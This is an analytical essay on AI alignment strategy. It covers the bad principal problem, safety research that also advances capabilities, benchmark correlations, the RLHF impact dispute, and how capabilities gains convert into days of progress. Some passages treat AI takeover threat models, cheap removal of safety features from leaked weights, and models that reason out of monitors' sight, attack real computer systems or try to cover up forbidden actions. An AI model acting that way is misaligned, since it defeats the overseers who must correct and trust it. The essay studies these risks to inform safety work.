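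Narrowing the outcome makes the conditions easier to meet. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni asks when it is right to help within a limited domain without grounds for thinking the world as a whole will gain. He would first want to expect good results within that domain. Second, he would want the project to have no large effects on other domains that could be either good or bad and are no more speculative than the intended ones. Research on humane slaughter of invertebrates seems to him to meet both conditions. Vegan advocacy does less well, because lower demand for meat frees farmland, where more plants grow and feed more wild animals, many of which may suffer. He thinks proposals to prevent human extinction fail even the first condition, which is a much stronger objection than that they have side effects.

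One commenter replied that nobody knows how land use would change without factory farming, and asked what it could mean for a chain of reasoning to be robust. DiGiovanni answered that he meant only a small fall in demand, and had been thinking in "pretty coarse-grained buckets" of robust and speculative effects. The framework therefore has no agreed threshold for how robust a side effect must be to count, so careful people can disagree when they apply it to the same project.

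### The case for a project as an argument

With the two conditions spelled out, the case for a project like the training method looks like this:

1. The project would make advanced AI better aligned than it would otherwise be.
2. Better alignment of this kind would make the future better on balance.
3. The project's off-target effects would not outweigh that gain.
4. Therefore the project would do more good than harm.

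Premises 1 and 3 are parts (i) and (ii) of implementation robustness, and premise 2 is outcome robustness. The conclusion follows if all three hold. DiGiovanni warns that people easily call a project robust after checking only one of the two conditions, or check part (i) of implementation robustness and forget part (ii).

**Does the method improve alignment?** The team can train one model with its method and another with the old one, and test which follows the raters' intentions more closely. A good result would support premise 1 for current models, though the improvement might not last. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further training can override the tendencies that human feedback instils, so those tendencies look like "a shallow behavioral gloss".

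The improvement might also have happened anyway. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advise governments, international organisations and foundations on funding alignment work. They point out that companies already have strong reasons to make their models more useful, so public money spent on alignment work that does this may replace company money. This is a real worry for a method that needs fewer ratings, because it saves companies money and they would have looked for a similar method themselves.

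**Does better alignment improve the future?** The team's experiments provide no evidence about this premise. The computer scientist David Duvenaud said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people might align very capable AI systems to particular people or groups and civilisation could still drift towards outcomes that no one wants, probably something like growth for its own sake. If he is right, premise 2 could fail even if every model did what its owner asked and no one intended harm. DiGiovanni's doubt about space colonisation is a weaker objection to the same premise, because it removes some of the grounds for confidence that better alignment does good but gives no reason to think that it does harm.

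**Do the side effects outweigh the gain?** Premise 3 is the hardest of the three to test because the team would have to estimate how much each change affects the risk of catastrophe, even if it measured the gain in capability and asked companies whether they had relaxed any precautions.

### Four problems with alignment work, sorted

Guest and colleagues describe four problems that could cause alignment work to increase large-scale risks. Each has a place in the framework:

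- The relative progress problem, in which alignment work advances capabilities more than safeguards, is mostly a failure of part (ii) of implementation robustness, although it becomes a failure of outcome robustness where aligned models attract more investment because they are aligned.
- The false sense of security problem, in which people overrate how safe AI is, also falls under part (ii) when the target is alignment.
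- The dangerous valley problem, in which a system becomes safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society, is a failure of outcome robustness, because the rise in alignment itself leads to the release.
- The bad principal problem, in which an AI system is aligned with someone who wants to misuse it, is a failure of outcome robustness too.

They list the problems roughly in order of expected harm, without trying to rank them rigorously, and the bad principal comes last. It is also the clearest example of a harm that better technique would not remove, because the harm grows as the technique improves.

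### The bad principal problem

A *principal* is a person or organisation that delegates work to someone else. Guest and colleagues define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended, so the developer is normally the principal. Their example of a bad principal is a totalitarian government that uses aligned AI for mass surveillance and entrenches its power. Better alignment helps such a government by making the system do more of what the government wants and by reducing the risk of accidents.

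Aligning a chatbot better with its developer can reduce misuse by customers. If the developer does not want it to help anyone build a weapon, it will refuse more reliably. But training a chatbot to serve its users' wishes can make misuse easier. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users, and only afterwards to avoid harm. The early version was better aligned with its users than the released one, and more dangerous. According to Guest and colleagues, it suggested to a tester posing as an anti-AI radical that he or she assassinate leading figures in the field, and it gave names.

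The danger grows with the power of the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. People who controlled an AGI could take over a country or the world, perhaps covertly or by manipulating the population into accepting them as leaders. A misaligned AGI would be of little use for such a takeover.

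Some philosophers regard this as true by definition, since a fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because an AGI could be aligned with the goals of everyone whose interests count morally, leaving nobody outside that group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so there may be a level that prevents an AI takeover without making the system a reliable tool for a dictator. (A system might also be obedient enough for one catastrophic act of misuse but not obedient enough to prevent a takeover.) They also distinguish *static* alignment, in which a system's goals match people's present goals, from *dynamic* alignment, in which its goals change as people's do. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a would-be dictator, but static alignment may turn into misalignment as people's goals change.

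Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off is likely in practice. Anyone who can retrain a model, even one that started out serving everyone, can use the same techniques to give it new goals. A government could coerce the developers into doing this. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI system supplies much of the feedback, acknowledged in 2022 that it could also make harmful systems easier to train. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine only a few techniques and call the matter necessarily speculative, so their case is a stronger reason to take the risk seriously than to accept any estimate of its size.

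Whether the trade is worth making depends on how bad a takeover by people would be compared with one by AI, and on how much the chance of each changes. A LessWrong post is titled *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. A commenter replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Both may be right, since human takeover could still turn out worse even if it is probably better. If better alignment reduced the chance of an AI takeover by three percentage points and raised the chance of a dictatorship by one, the trade would do harm only if the dictatorship were more than three times as bad as the AI takeover.

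### Keeping aligned AI from bad principals

Guest and colleagues propose measures for each stage of misuse. Before misuse occurs, governments could license the development of powerful AI, refuse licences to actors likely to be malicious, and control access to the large computing clusters that training requires. In 2023 they thought it more important to stop malicious actors from obtaining systems that others had built. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy the model and retrain it. They cite research from that year in which removing most of a language model's safety features took a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers.

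They therefore recommend better security at AI companies and possible limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models. The public could still use those models through a website, where the developer keeps some control over what the models do. Once misuse is under way, defenders could use AI to repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, and courts could punish offenders.

Most of these measures work only if the government is not itself the bad principal. A totalitarian state would be unlikely to deny itself a licence, although other countries could restrict its supply of chips. Guest and colleagues also concede that restricting large clusters might concentrate power, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the same tension over publishing model weights. Publication gives more people the means to misuse a model, while secrecy leaves powerful AI under the control of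 a few actors, which is one of the conditions for a catastrophic seizure of power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suggest looking for technical ways to prevent an AI takeover that do not give anyone fine-grained control over what AI systems do. One candidate is robustness research, which makes a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs and so harder to redirect. But if the system's goals were bad from the start, the same stability would make them harder to correct. They are more hopeful about social measures such as outside risk assessments, liability for harm and less racing between competitors, which plausibly lower the risks of both takeover and misuse. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by a system's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by ordinary users.

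None of them concludes that alignment research should stop. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that it may be worth doing even if it inevitably makes misuse more likely, depending on how much each risk changes. Guest and colleagues go further and call alignment efforts "extremely valuable", because they expect institutions can generally avoid or reduce all four problems enough to make the work highly beneficial. They are judging how well the remedies would work, which for the bad principal problem depends heavily on who governs.

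## Safety research that also advances capabilities

The first of the four problems Guest and colleagues list is alignment work that advances capabilities more than it advances safeguards. Few people deny that this can happen, but there is disagreement about how much it matters when so many others are advancing capabilities anyway, and about what safety researchers should give up to avoid it.

### Four channels from safety to capabilities

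The broadest way safety research advances capabilities is by making models more useful, since techniques that make a model safer often make it a better product. For example, researchers proposed *debate*, a training method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, as safety work, but they also described how it could make a system more accurate at classifying images. A more useful product earns money that its developer can spend on training the next model, and it attracts competitors. Guest and colleagues cite a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Better models also speed up the research that produces their successors. Work aimed purely at reducing risk can have the same effects, since a developer will use a less dangerous model in more settings.

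Safety research can also produce ideas that capabilities researchers use. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained neural networks, and they hope to detect deception by AI systems. In 2023, Poli and colleagues wrote that their work on increasing the amount of text a model can process at once "would not have been possible" without inspiration from this field.

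Money and computing power meant for safety can go directly to capabilities research. A researcher can describe a capabilities project as safety work in a grant application. Funders will struggle to tell the difference, because both kinds of work need the same hardware and skills, and reasonable people disagree about whether a project mainly serves safety or capabilities. Guest and colleagues worry most about large programmes with vague briefs, such as some early proposals for a "CERN for AI safety".

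People who warn that AI could be very dangerous usually imply that it could be very powerful, and some listeners find that power attractive. Concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the leading companies in capabilities research.

Guest and colleagues suspect that safety research adds little to capabilities progress through stray insights or extra interest in AI, since many people already work on capabilities and AI already gets so much attention. The effect of making models more useful is harder to dismiss and harder to avoid. A team can keep an insight private, but alignment itself makes models more obedient and therefore more commercially appealing.

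### Tests for acceptable work

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a test that a research team can run on its own method. The team measures how much the method improves a safety metric and how it affects general capabilities, such as image recognition accuracy or video game scores. The method clearly helps if it improves only safety, but its effect on overall safety is uncertain if it improves both. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to show that a method improves the balance between the two, which they also call the safety-capabilities ratio, and advise more cautious researchers to aim for almost no gain in capabilities.

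This test compares safety work with what would have happened by default. Plenty of capabilities research also makes models safer. Pretraining, the initial training on a large body of data, makes models both more accurate and more robust. A safety researcher who raises a safety score just by building a more accurate model has therefore done what ordinary progress would have done anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection, the task of noticing unusual inputs or behaviour, to show that researchers can do better. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy.

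A team can sometimes pass the test by narrowing its goal. For example, making a model more truthful may mean making it more accurate, better calibrated (confident to the right degree) or more honest. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest working on calibration and honesty.

Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers already have enough neglected problems to work on, and that the rest of the field will supply the capable models. Other researchers argue that a well-intentioned organisation should race ahead of its careless rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably keep such a lead, and say that putting the resources into safety research might reduce risk more.

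The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a broader version of this idea two decades earlier. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term *differential technological development* to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. Bostrom thought people probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but could influence the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, illustrates why order matters by imagining that people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. They could then have prevented the massive pandemics that followed in the New World.

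Nielsen's main objection is that nobody can reliably say which technologies count as protective. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looked defensive, would make the United States more willing to strike first. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today.

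This vagueness leaves room for self-serving judgement. The forum post *a note about differential technological development* discusses researchers who say their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. One commenter replied that most of the ways such work might help alignment lie in the future, so people can reach any conclusion they like, and will want to conclude that their own work does good. Hendrycks and Mazeika's test offers some protection against this because it requires measurements, but these cover only a method's effects on a model, not its effects on investment or competition.

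### A good ratio with a harmful total effect

A project can improve the ratio of safety to capabilities and still do harm overall, so even perfect measurements of both would not be enough to show that it does good. Suppose AI currently has a safety level of 20 and a capabilities level of 40 on some pair of scales, a ratio of 0.5. A project that raises safety by 3 and capabilities by 1 improves the ratio to 23/41, or about 0.56. But if each added unit of safety has a value of 1 and each added unit of capabilities has a value of -4, the project's total effect is $3-4=-1$.

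With $\beta$ for the value of a unit of safety and $\kappa$ for that of a unit of capabilities (negative if capabilities do harm), a project with some gain in capabilities does good only if

$$\beta\,\Delta S+\kappa\,\Delta C>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{\Delta S}{\Delta C}>\frac{-\kappa}{\beta}$$

This condition depends on how much harm a unit of capabilities does compared with the good a unit of safety does, not on the existing ratio of 0.5. A test on a single model cannot measure this relative harm. The next table compares three imaginary projects at two levels of relative harm.

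| Project | Safety gain | Capabilities gain | Ratio | Total effect if capabilities cost 4 per unit | Total effect if they cost 1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | No limit | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The strictest version of the test allows only projects with no effect on capabilities. Project C passes it but achieves very little, and the test rejects project B even though B does at least twenty times as much good under either estimate of the harm from advancing capabilities. The strict test also rules out project A, which is useful if the higher estimate is right, but it can reject the best project available.

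### What Safetywashing measured

Any such test needs a safety metric that measures something other than capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the field's standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks, do this. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Hendrycks also worked on this paper.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which included tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. The scores formed a matrix $B$ with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because of its units. Principal component analysis then found the weighting of the benchmarks, $PC_1$, along which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score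 is its weighted total:

$$\text{Capabilities score}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' scores. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, for example, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, reversing the safety scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100 percent when two rankings are identical and −100 percent when one is the reverse of the other. They treated any correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

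| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups of people equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
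| Resisting human-written prompts that try to get around safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harm in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

They counted around half of the safety benchmarks as closely tied to general capabilities, and found that people had been poor at guessing which ones. Tests of moral knowledge tracked capabilities, but tests of how models behave in moral situations did not. Older robustness tests, which garble or rephrase a question, mostly tracked capabilities, while tests of resistance to jailbreaks did not.

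Sometimes the formula for the score decides the result. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of two terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(P-C)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(1-P)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right when it states that confidence. Suppose one model always claims 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, while another always claims 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better), purely because one is more accurate. Among the language models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based on calibration error alone.

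### What the correlations cannot show

All of these figures compare finished models with one another, so they do not measure what a safety project does to capabilities. Larger models may do better on TruthfulQA because they know more. That would produce a high correlation even if a method that stopped a given model from repeating misconceptions left its other abilities unchanged. The correlation would then come from the effect of capabilities on the safety score, whereas a capabilities externality is an effect of the safety method on capabilities. The correlation could also be confounded, since companies that spend more on training large models may also spend more on making them safe. Measuring an externality requires a test like Hendrycks and Mazeika's, which compares the same model with and without the method.

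Ren and colleagues recognize that researchers can hold the model constant, but argue that norms requiring this tend to break down because, once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will raise their scores by the easiest route, which is often a bigger model. The paper's findings are therefore better evidence about the incentives benchmarks create than about the side effects of particular projects.

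Low correlations also need careful interpretation. A benchmark that scored models at random would have no systematic correlation with capabilities, but it would be useless. The strongly negative correlation for weapons knowledge is nearly automatic, because WMDP lowers a model's score for each dangerous question it answers correctly. It still supports one of the paper's general conclusions, that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

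Later work suggests that such correlations can also be unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of 0.85 with its general knowledge, but across 20 models the correlation was only 0.16. There also seemed to be a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation between them was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and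 colleagues tested 26 chat models, so their largest correlations are fairly reliable, but the moderate ones could change with a different selection of models.

Wang and colleagues also confirmed that the choice of metric matters. R-Judge results had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge when they averaged performance on harmless and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they used harmless records alone. R-Judge's official score is also flawed. A program that answers "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Wang and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory and ran each model only once per benchmark.

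*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises the possibility that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot. Better statistics would not solve this problem. On that view, a model's safety depends partly on its capabilities, and also on its users and circumstances. If so, separate scores for safety and capabilities are useful summaries, but no project is guaranteed to change one without changing the other.

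### The dispute over human feedback

Benchmarks don't measure a technique's effects once companies start selling it. The best-documented argument about those effects concerns RLHF, which safety researchers helped to develop and companies later used in commercial chatbots.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano defends the work he did on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argues that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems without first putting the basic solutions into practice. At the time, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He wanted to show that it worked and then study its failures, such as bad answers that look good to raters. More ambitious proposals, including debate, use many of the same components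 as RLHF.

He thought the work had advanced capabilities only slightly. Imitation learning, which trains a model to copy examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered to their profits. Safety researchers were also a small group who weren't trying to speed up capabilities, so he expected them to account for little of the progress. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI, including early work on language models, had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period.

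A critic in the comments gave a much higher estimate. They argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF added at least $5 billion.

Part of this disagreement was about what to count. Christiano at first found $10 billion unreasonable. The critic explained that the relevant total for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. They still disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF.

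Christiano assumed that OpenAI could have trained a chatbot on good sample conversations and had similar success. He thought ChatGPT impressed people because it was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. They would soon have noticed, probably when GPT-4 came out. The critic assumed that a chatbot without RLHF would have been much harder to control, and that nobody else was close to developing the technique. The only other company with its own RLHF training was Anthropic, whose staff largely overlapped with the people who had done the original work. Christiano pointed out that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and would probably have done something equally good anyway. The critic replied that Schulman was motivated by safety, so his example didn't show that a purely commercial team would have done the same.

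The evidence was thin on both sides. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, on answers that human reviewers rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better, but other commenters noted that the two might also differ in their training data, confounding the comparison. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to lack RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". That argument relied on an outsider's guess about Microsoft's methods, and another participant thought the company had simply trained the chatbot poorly. Both observations could be accurate, because RLHF may improve typical answers only slightly but greatly improve a chatbot's behaviour when users try to provoke it, and large companies care about both.

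The critic's figure also doesn't measure the safety researchers' counterfactual impact, since others might have developed RLHF later. The benefits need the same correction, so Christiano's defence holds only if the head start was worth more to alignment than to commerce. He thinks it was, because his team did the work before it had much commercial importance and others could start on the next problems sooner. But he concedes that much of the follow-up research did not work on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it needed. In hindsight, he says, the strongest argument against the work's impact is that researchers could have waited and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models. This seriously weakens the case for the early work, though it affects the size of the benefit more than that of the harm.

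Christiano wants researchers to justify each RLHF project by the failures it addresses, such as models that appear to know something but don't tell their users. He does not claim that all work involving RLHF is good for safety.

### Interpretability in late 2026

Interpretability research can advance capabilities, but less directly than RLHF, because it mostly tries to find out what is going on inside a model rather than change how the model behaves. Poli and colleagues' work on longer texts shows that interpretability research can contribute to capabilities, but one example is little evidence of how often this happens.

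The field's aims have since become more practical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly, with experiments to measure its progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to focus on completely understanding how models work. Over the previous year, it had given more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

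Developers may be losing a relatively easy way to check on their models, which is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. More capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. It also investigates why models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions.

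The new priorities probably change how interpretability affects capabilities. Trying to explain a whole network could reveal a better way to design one. Investigating why a model covers up its actions is more like fixing a faulty product, because the developer can use the answer to train a model that customers trust more. A monitor gives the model no new abilities, but it might lead a company to deploy the model in riskier settings. More useful models and wider deployment may therefore become more important side effects than incidental insights into network design.

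Hendrycks and Mazeika advise letting others build the capable models. Lindsey's team studies failures that people could not have observed in the weaker systems of 2022, so some safety research did have to wait for more capable models. Interpretability researchers did not have to build those models themselves, which supports the advice. But Anthropic, which employs the team, is one of the companies that built them.

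### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to choose different topics. Guest and colleagues suggest work on AI systems that avoid gaining unnecessary power, on honesty, on anomaly detection, and on small-scale demonstrations of dangerous failures, though some of the experts who reviewed their paper disagreed with their examples. They also want applicants for safety funding to explain in detail how a project reduces risk, and outside experts to criticise that explanation. The best topics may already have funding, so the next grant would have to go to a project with a less favourable ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. Ren and colleagues would also change the incentives by asking anyone who creates a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capabilities.

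Instead of publishing a finding that helps both safety and capabilities, a team could also share it only with people who are building safeguards for powerful systems. Guest and colleagues reported in 2023 that the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had expressed some intention to help with such sharing. But Guest and colleagues also say that restricted sharing will often be a mistake, because it goes against scientific norms of openness and makes it harder for others to check a finding or build on it.

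Past cases offer some evidence of when secrecy works. Sandberg finds that bans tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the spread of advanced encryption and largely failed, partly because algorithms and code are so easy to copy. A training method is as easy to copy once someone has described it. US secrecy orders on patents seem to have worked better. They kept inventions out of the public domain and reduced later work based on them, even after the government lifted the orders. A safety team would welcome less follow-up work on an insight into capabilities, but not on a method that it hoped others would improve.

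Christiano objects that this kind of caution could reduce safety overall. If safety researchers avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful, they might do hardly any engineering, and would then be badly prepared to put their ideas into practice. A strict rule would also exclude a lot of valuable work. Unreliability is one of the main reasons companies don't use AI in many jobs, so almost any method that makes real systems more dependable will also make them more valuable.

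The trade may also be a poor one if safety researchers are a small part of the field, because their restraint would slow capabilities only slightly while safety would lose a large share of its possible projects. This argument assumes that a safety researcher contributes about as much to capabilities as any other researcher. The critic of RLHF, who credited a small group with a very large effect, would reject that assumption.

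Whether to publish may depend on the finding. Keeping it secret does little harm if competitors are unlikely to discover it soon and it can improve safety without being widely known. An idea for a better network design that comes out of interpretability research could meet both conditions. A new alignment method usually doesn't, because it has to be widely known to improve safety.

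## Effects on when powerful AI arrives and is deployed

The main reason to keep a capabilities insight secret is that publishing it could make powerful AI arrive sooner. If the insight came from an alignment project, that would be an off-target effect. Better alignment can also speed up deployment, because companies release well-behaved models sooner. This downstream effect would remain even if the project added nothing to capabilities. Some arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect on capabilities, but the effect on deployment depends on what companies and governments would otherwise have done.

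### Converting a capabilities gain into days

*Algorithmic efficiency* is a measure of how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast it improves. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. On this scale a model's capability $C$ depends on $F$, the number of arithmetic operations in its training:

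$$C=k\ln F+b$$

Here $k$ is how much extra computation helps and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated $k$ from three families of LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. They then estimated how fast $b$ had risen among the best models of each period. Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six every year.

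Suppose a safety team's new method happens to make training 10 percent more efficient. Ordinary progress would deliver the same gain after $t$ years, where $6^t=1.1$:

$$t=\frac{\ln 1.1}{\ln 6}\approx 0.053\text{ years}\approx 19\text{ days}$$

About nineteen gains of this size equal a year of algorithmic progress. A single gain is small, but a research field that produced several every year would have a noticeable effect.

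The 19-day figure counts only algorithmic progress, but developers also keep buying more computing power. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a 10 percent gain in efficiency adds $0.168\times\ln 1.1\approx 0.016$ to a model's capability, while the best models improve by about 0.55 a year from all causes. The gain therefore brings a given capability forward by about $0.016/0.55\approx 0.029$ years, or 11 days. It would be the full 19 days if computing power stopped growing.

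The gap between these two figures depends on how much of the progress comes from algorithms. On Ho and colleagues' central estimates, the share is a little over half. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, puts it higher in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. If "dominated" means nine tenths, and the overall pace and $k$ stay the same, the equation implies that efficiency improves about 19-fold a year. A 10 percent gain is then worth 12 days.

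Other estimates of the yearly rate vary more widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose by a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year. At the high end, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year.

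| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | What a 10 percent gain is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Calculated from Patel and Han, small models | 55 days |
| 4 times | Ho and colleagues, using LLaMA 2 | 25 days |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 19 days |
| 10 times | Rumours mentioned by Davidson | 15 days |
| 20 times | Ho and colleagues, using LLaMA 3.1 | 12 days |
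| 50 times | Ho and colleagues, top of their range | 9 days |

The bottom of Ho and colleagues' range is no improvement at all, for which the conversion has no answer.

The rate may also have changed since their data ended. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published on how badly 13 of its models predict text from its codebase. Since about February 2026, the error has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. Both more computing power and better algorithms lower the error, so this doesn't show that algorithmic efficiency is improving seven times faster. But if algorithmic progress has sped up at all, 19 days is now too high.

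The 10 percent figure could be a larger source of error, because many algorithmic ideas help more as training runs grow. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network works on each input. The design might make small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A safety team that tested it on small models would think it was worth 19 days, but for the largest developers it would be worth about nine months.

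These figures all assume that nobody else would have found the idea. If other researchers would have found it a year later, it brings forward a model finished within that year. A model due in three years would have included the idea anyway, so its date moves only through further work that the head start made possible. A team that thinks there is a 75 percent chance that someone else would have found the idea before the date that matters should reduce its estimate from 19 days to about five.

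Small gains in efficiency may matter more where governments rely on limits to computing power, because each gain lowers the size of cluster that those limits have to cover. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that Kaplan's $10^{26}$ figure is bad news for international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs that little computation, the post reasons, clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous one. A commenter replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest could have used more.

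### Safe enough to sell

A model's developer decides when to deploy it, and better alignment can lead the developer to deploy it too early. Guest and colleagues describe a dangerous valley in which a system is safe enough to sell but not safe enough for society. The valley exists because the developer gets a large share of the profit from a release but bears only a small share of the damage.

Suppose a developer would earn 10 from releasing a system and lose 100, roughly the value of the company, in a catastrophe, while society as a whole would gain 50 and lose 5,000. Releasing the system then benefits the developer on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent, but it benefits society only if the chance is below 1 percent.

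| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | No | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | Yes | −200 |
| 0.5% | 9.5 | Yes | 25 |

Alignment research that lowers the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent makes society worse off by 200, and further research that lowers it to 0.5 percent makes society better off by 225. The whole programme is therefore worth 25 if the developer waits for it to finish before release. If the developer releases when the risk is 5 percent, society is 200 worse off than before the research began.

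The result reverses if the developer would have released the system at 20 percent anyway. Society's expected value would then have been −950 without the research, and the research that did harm in the table would raise it to −200. The valley is therefore dangerous only when somebody would have held back the less aligned system. If the developer is careless or fears losing a race, that is a reason to do the research.

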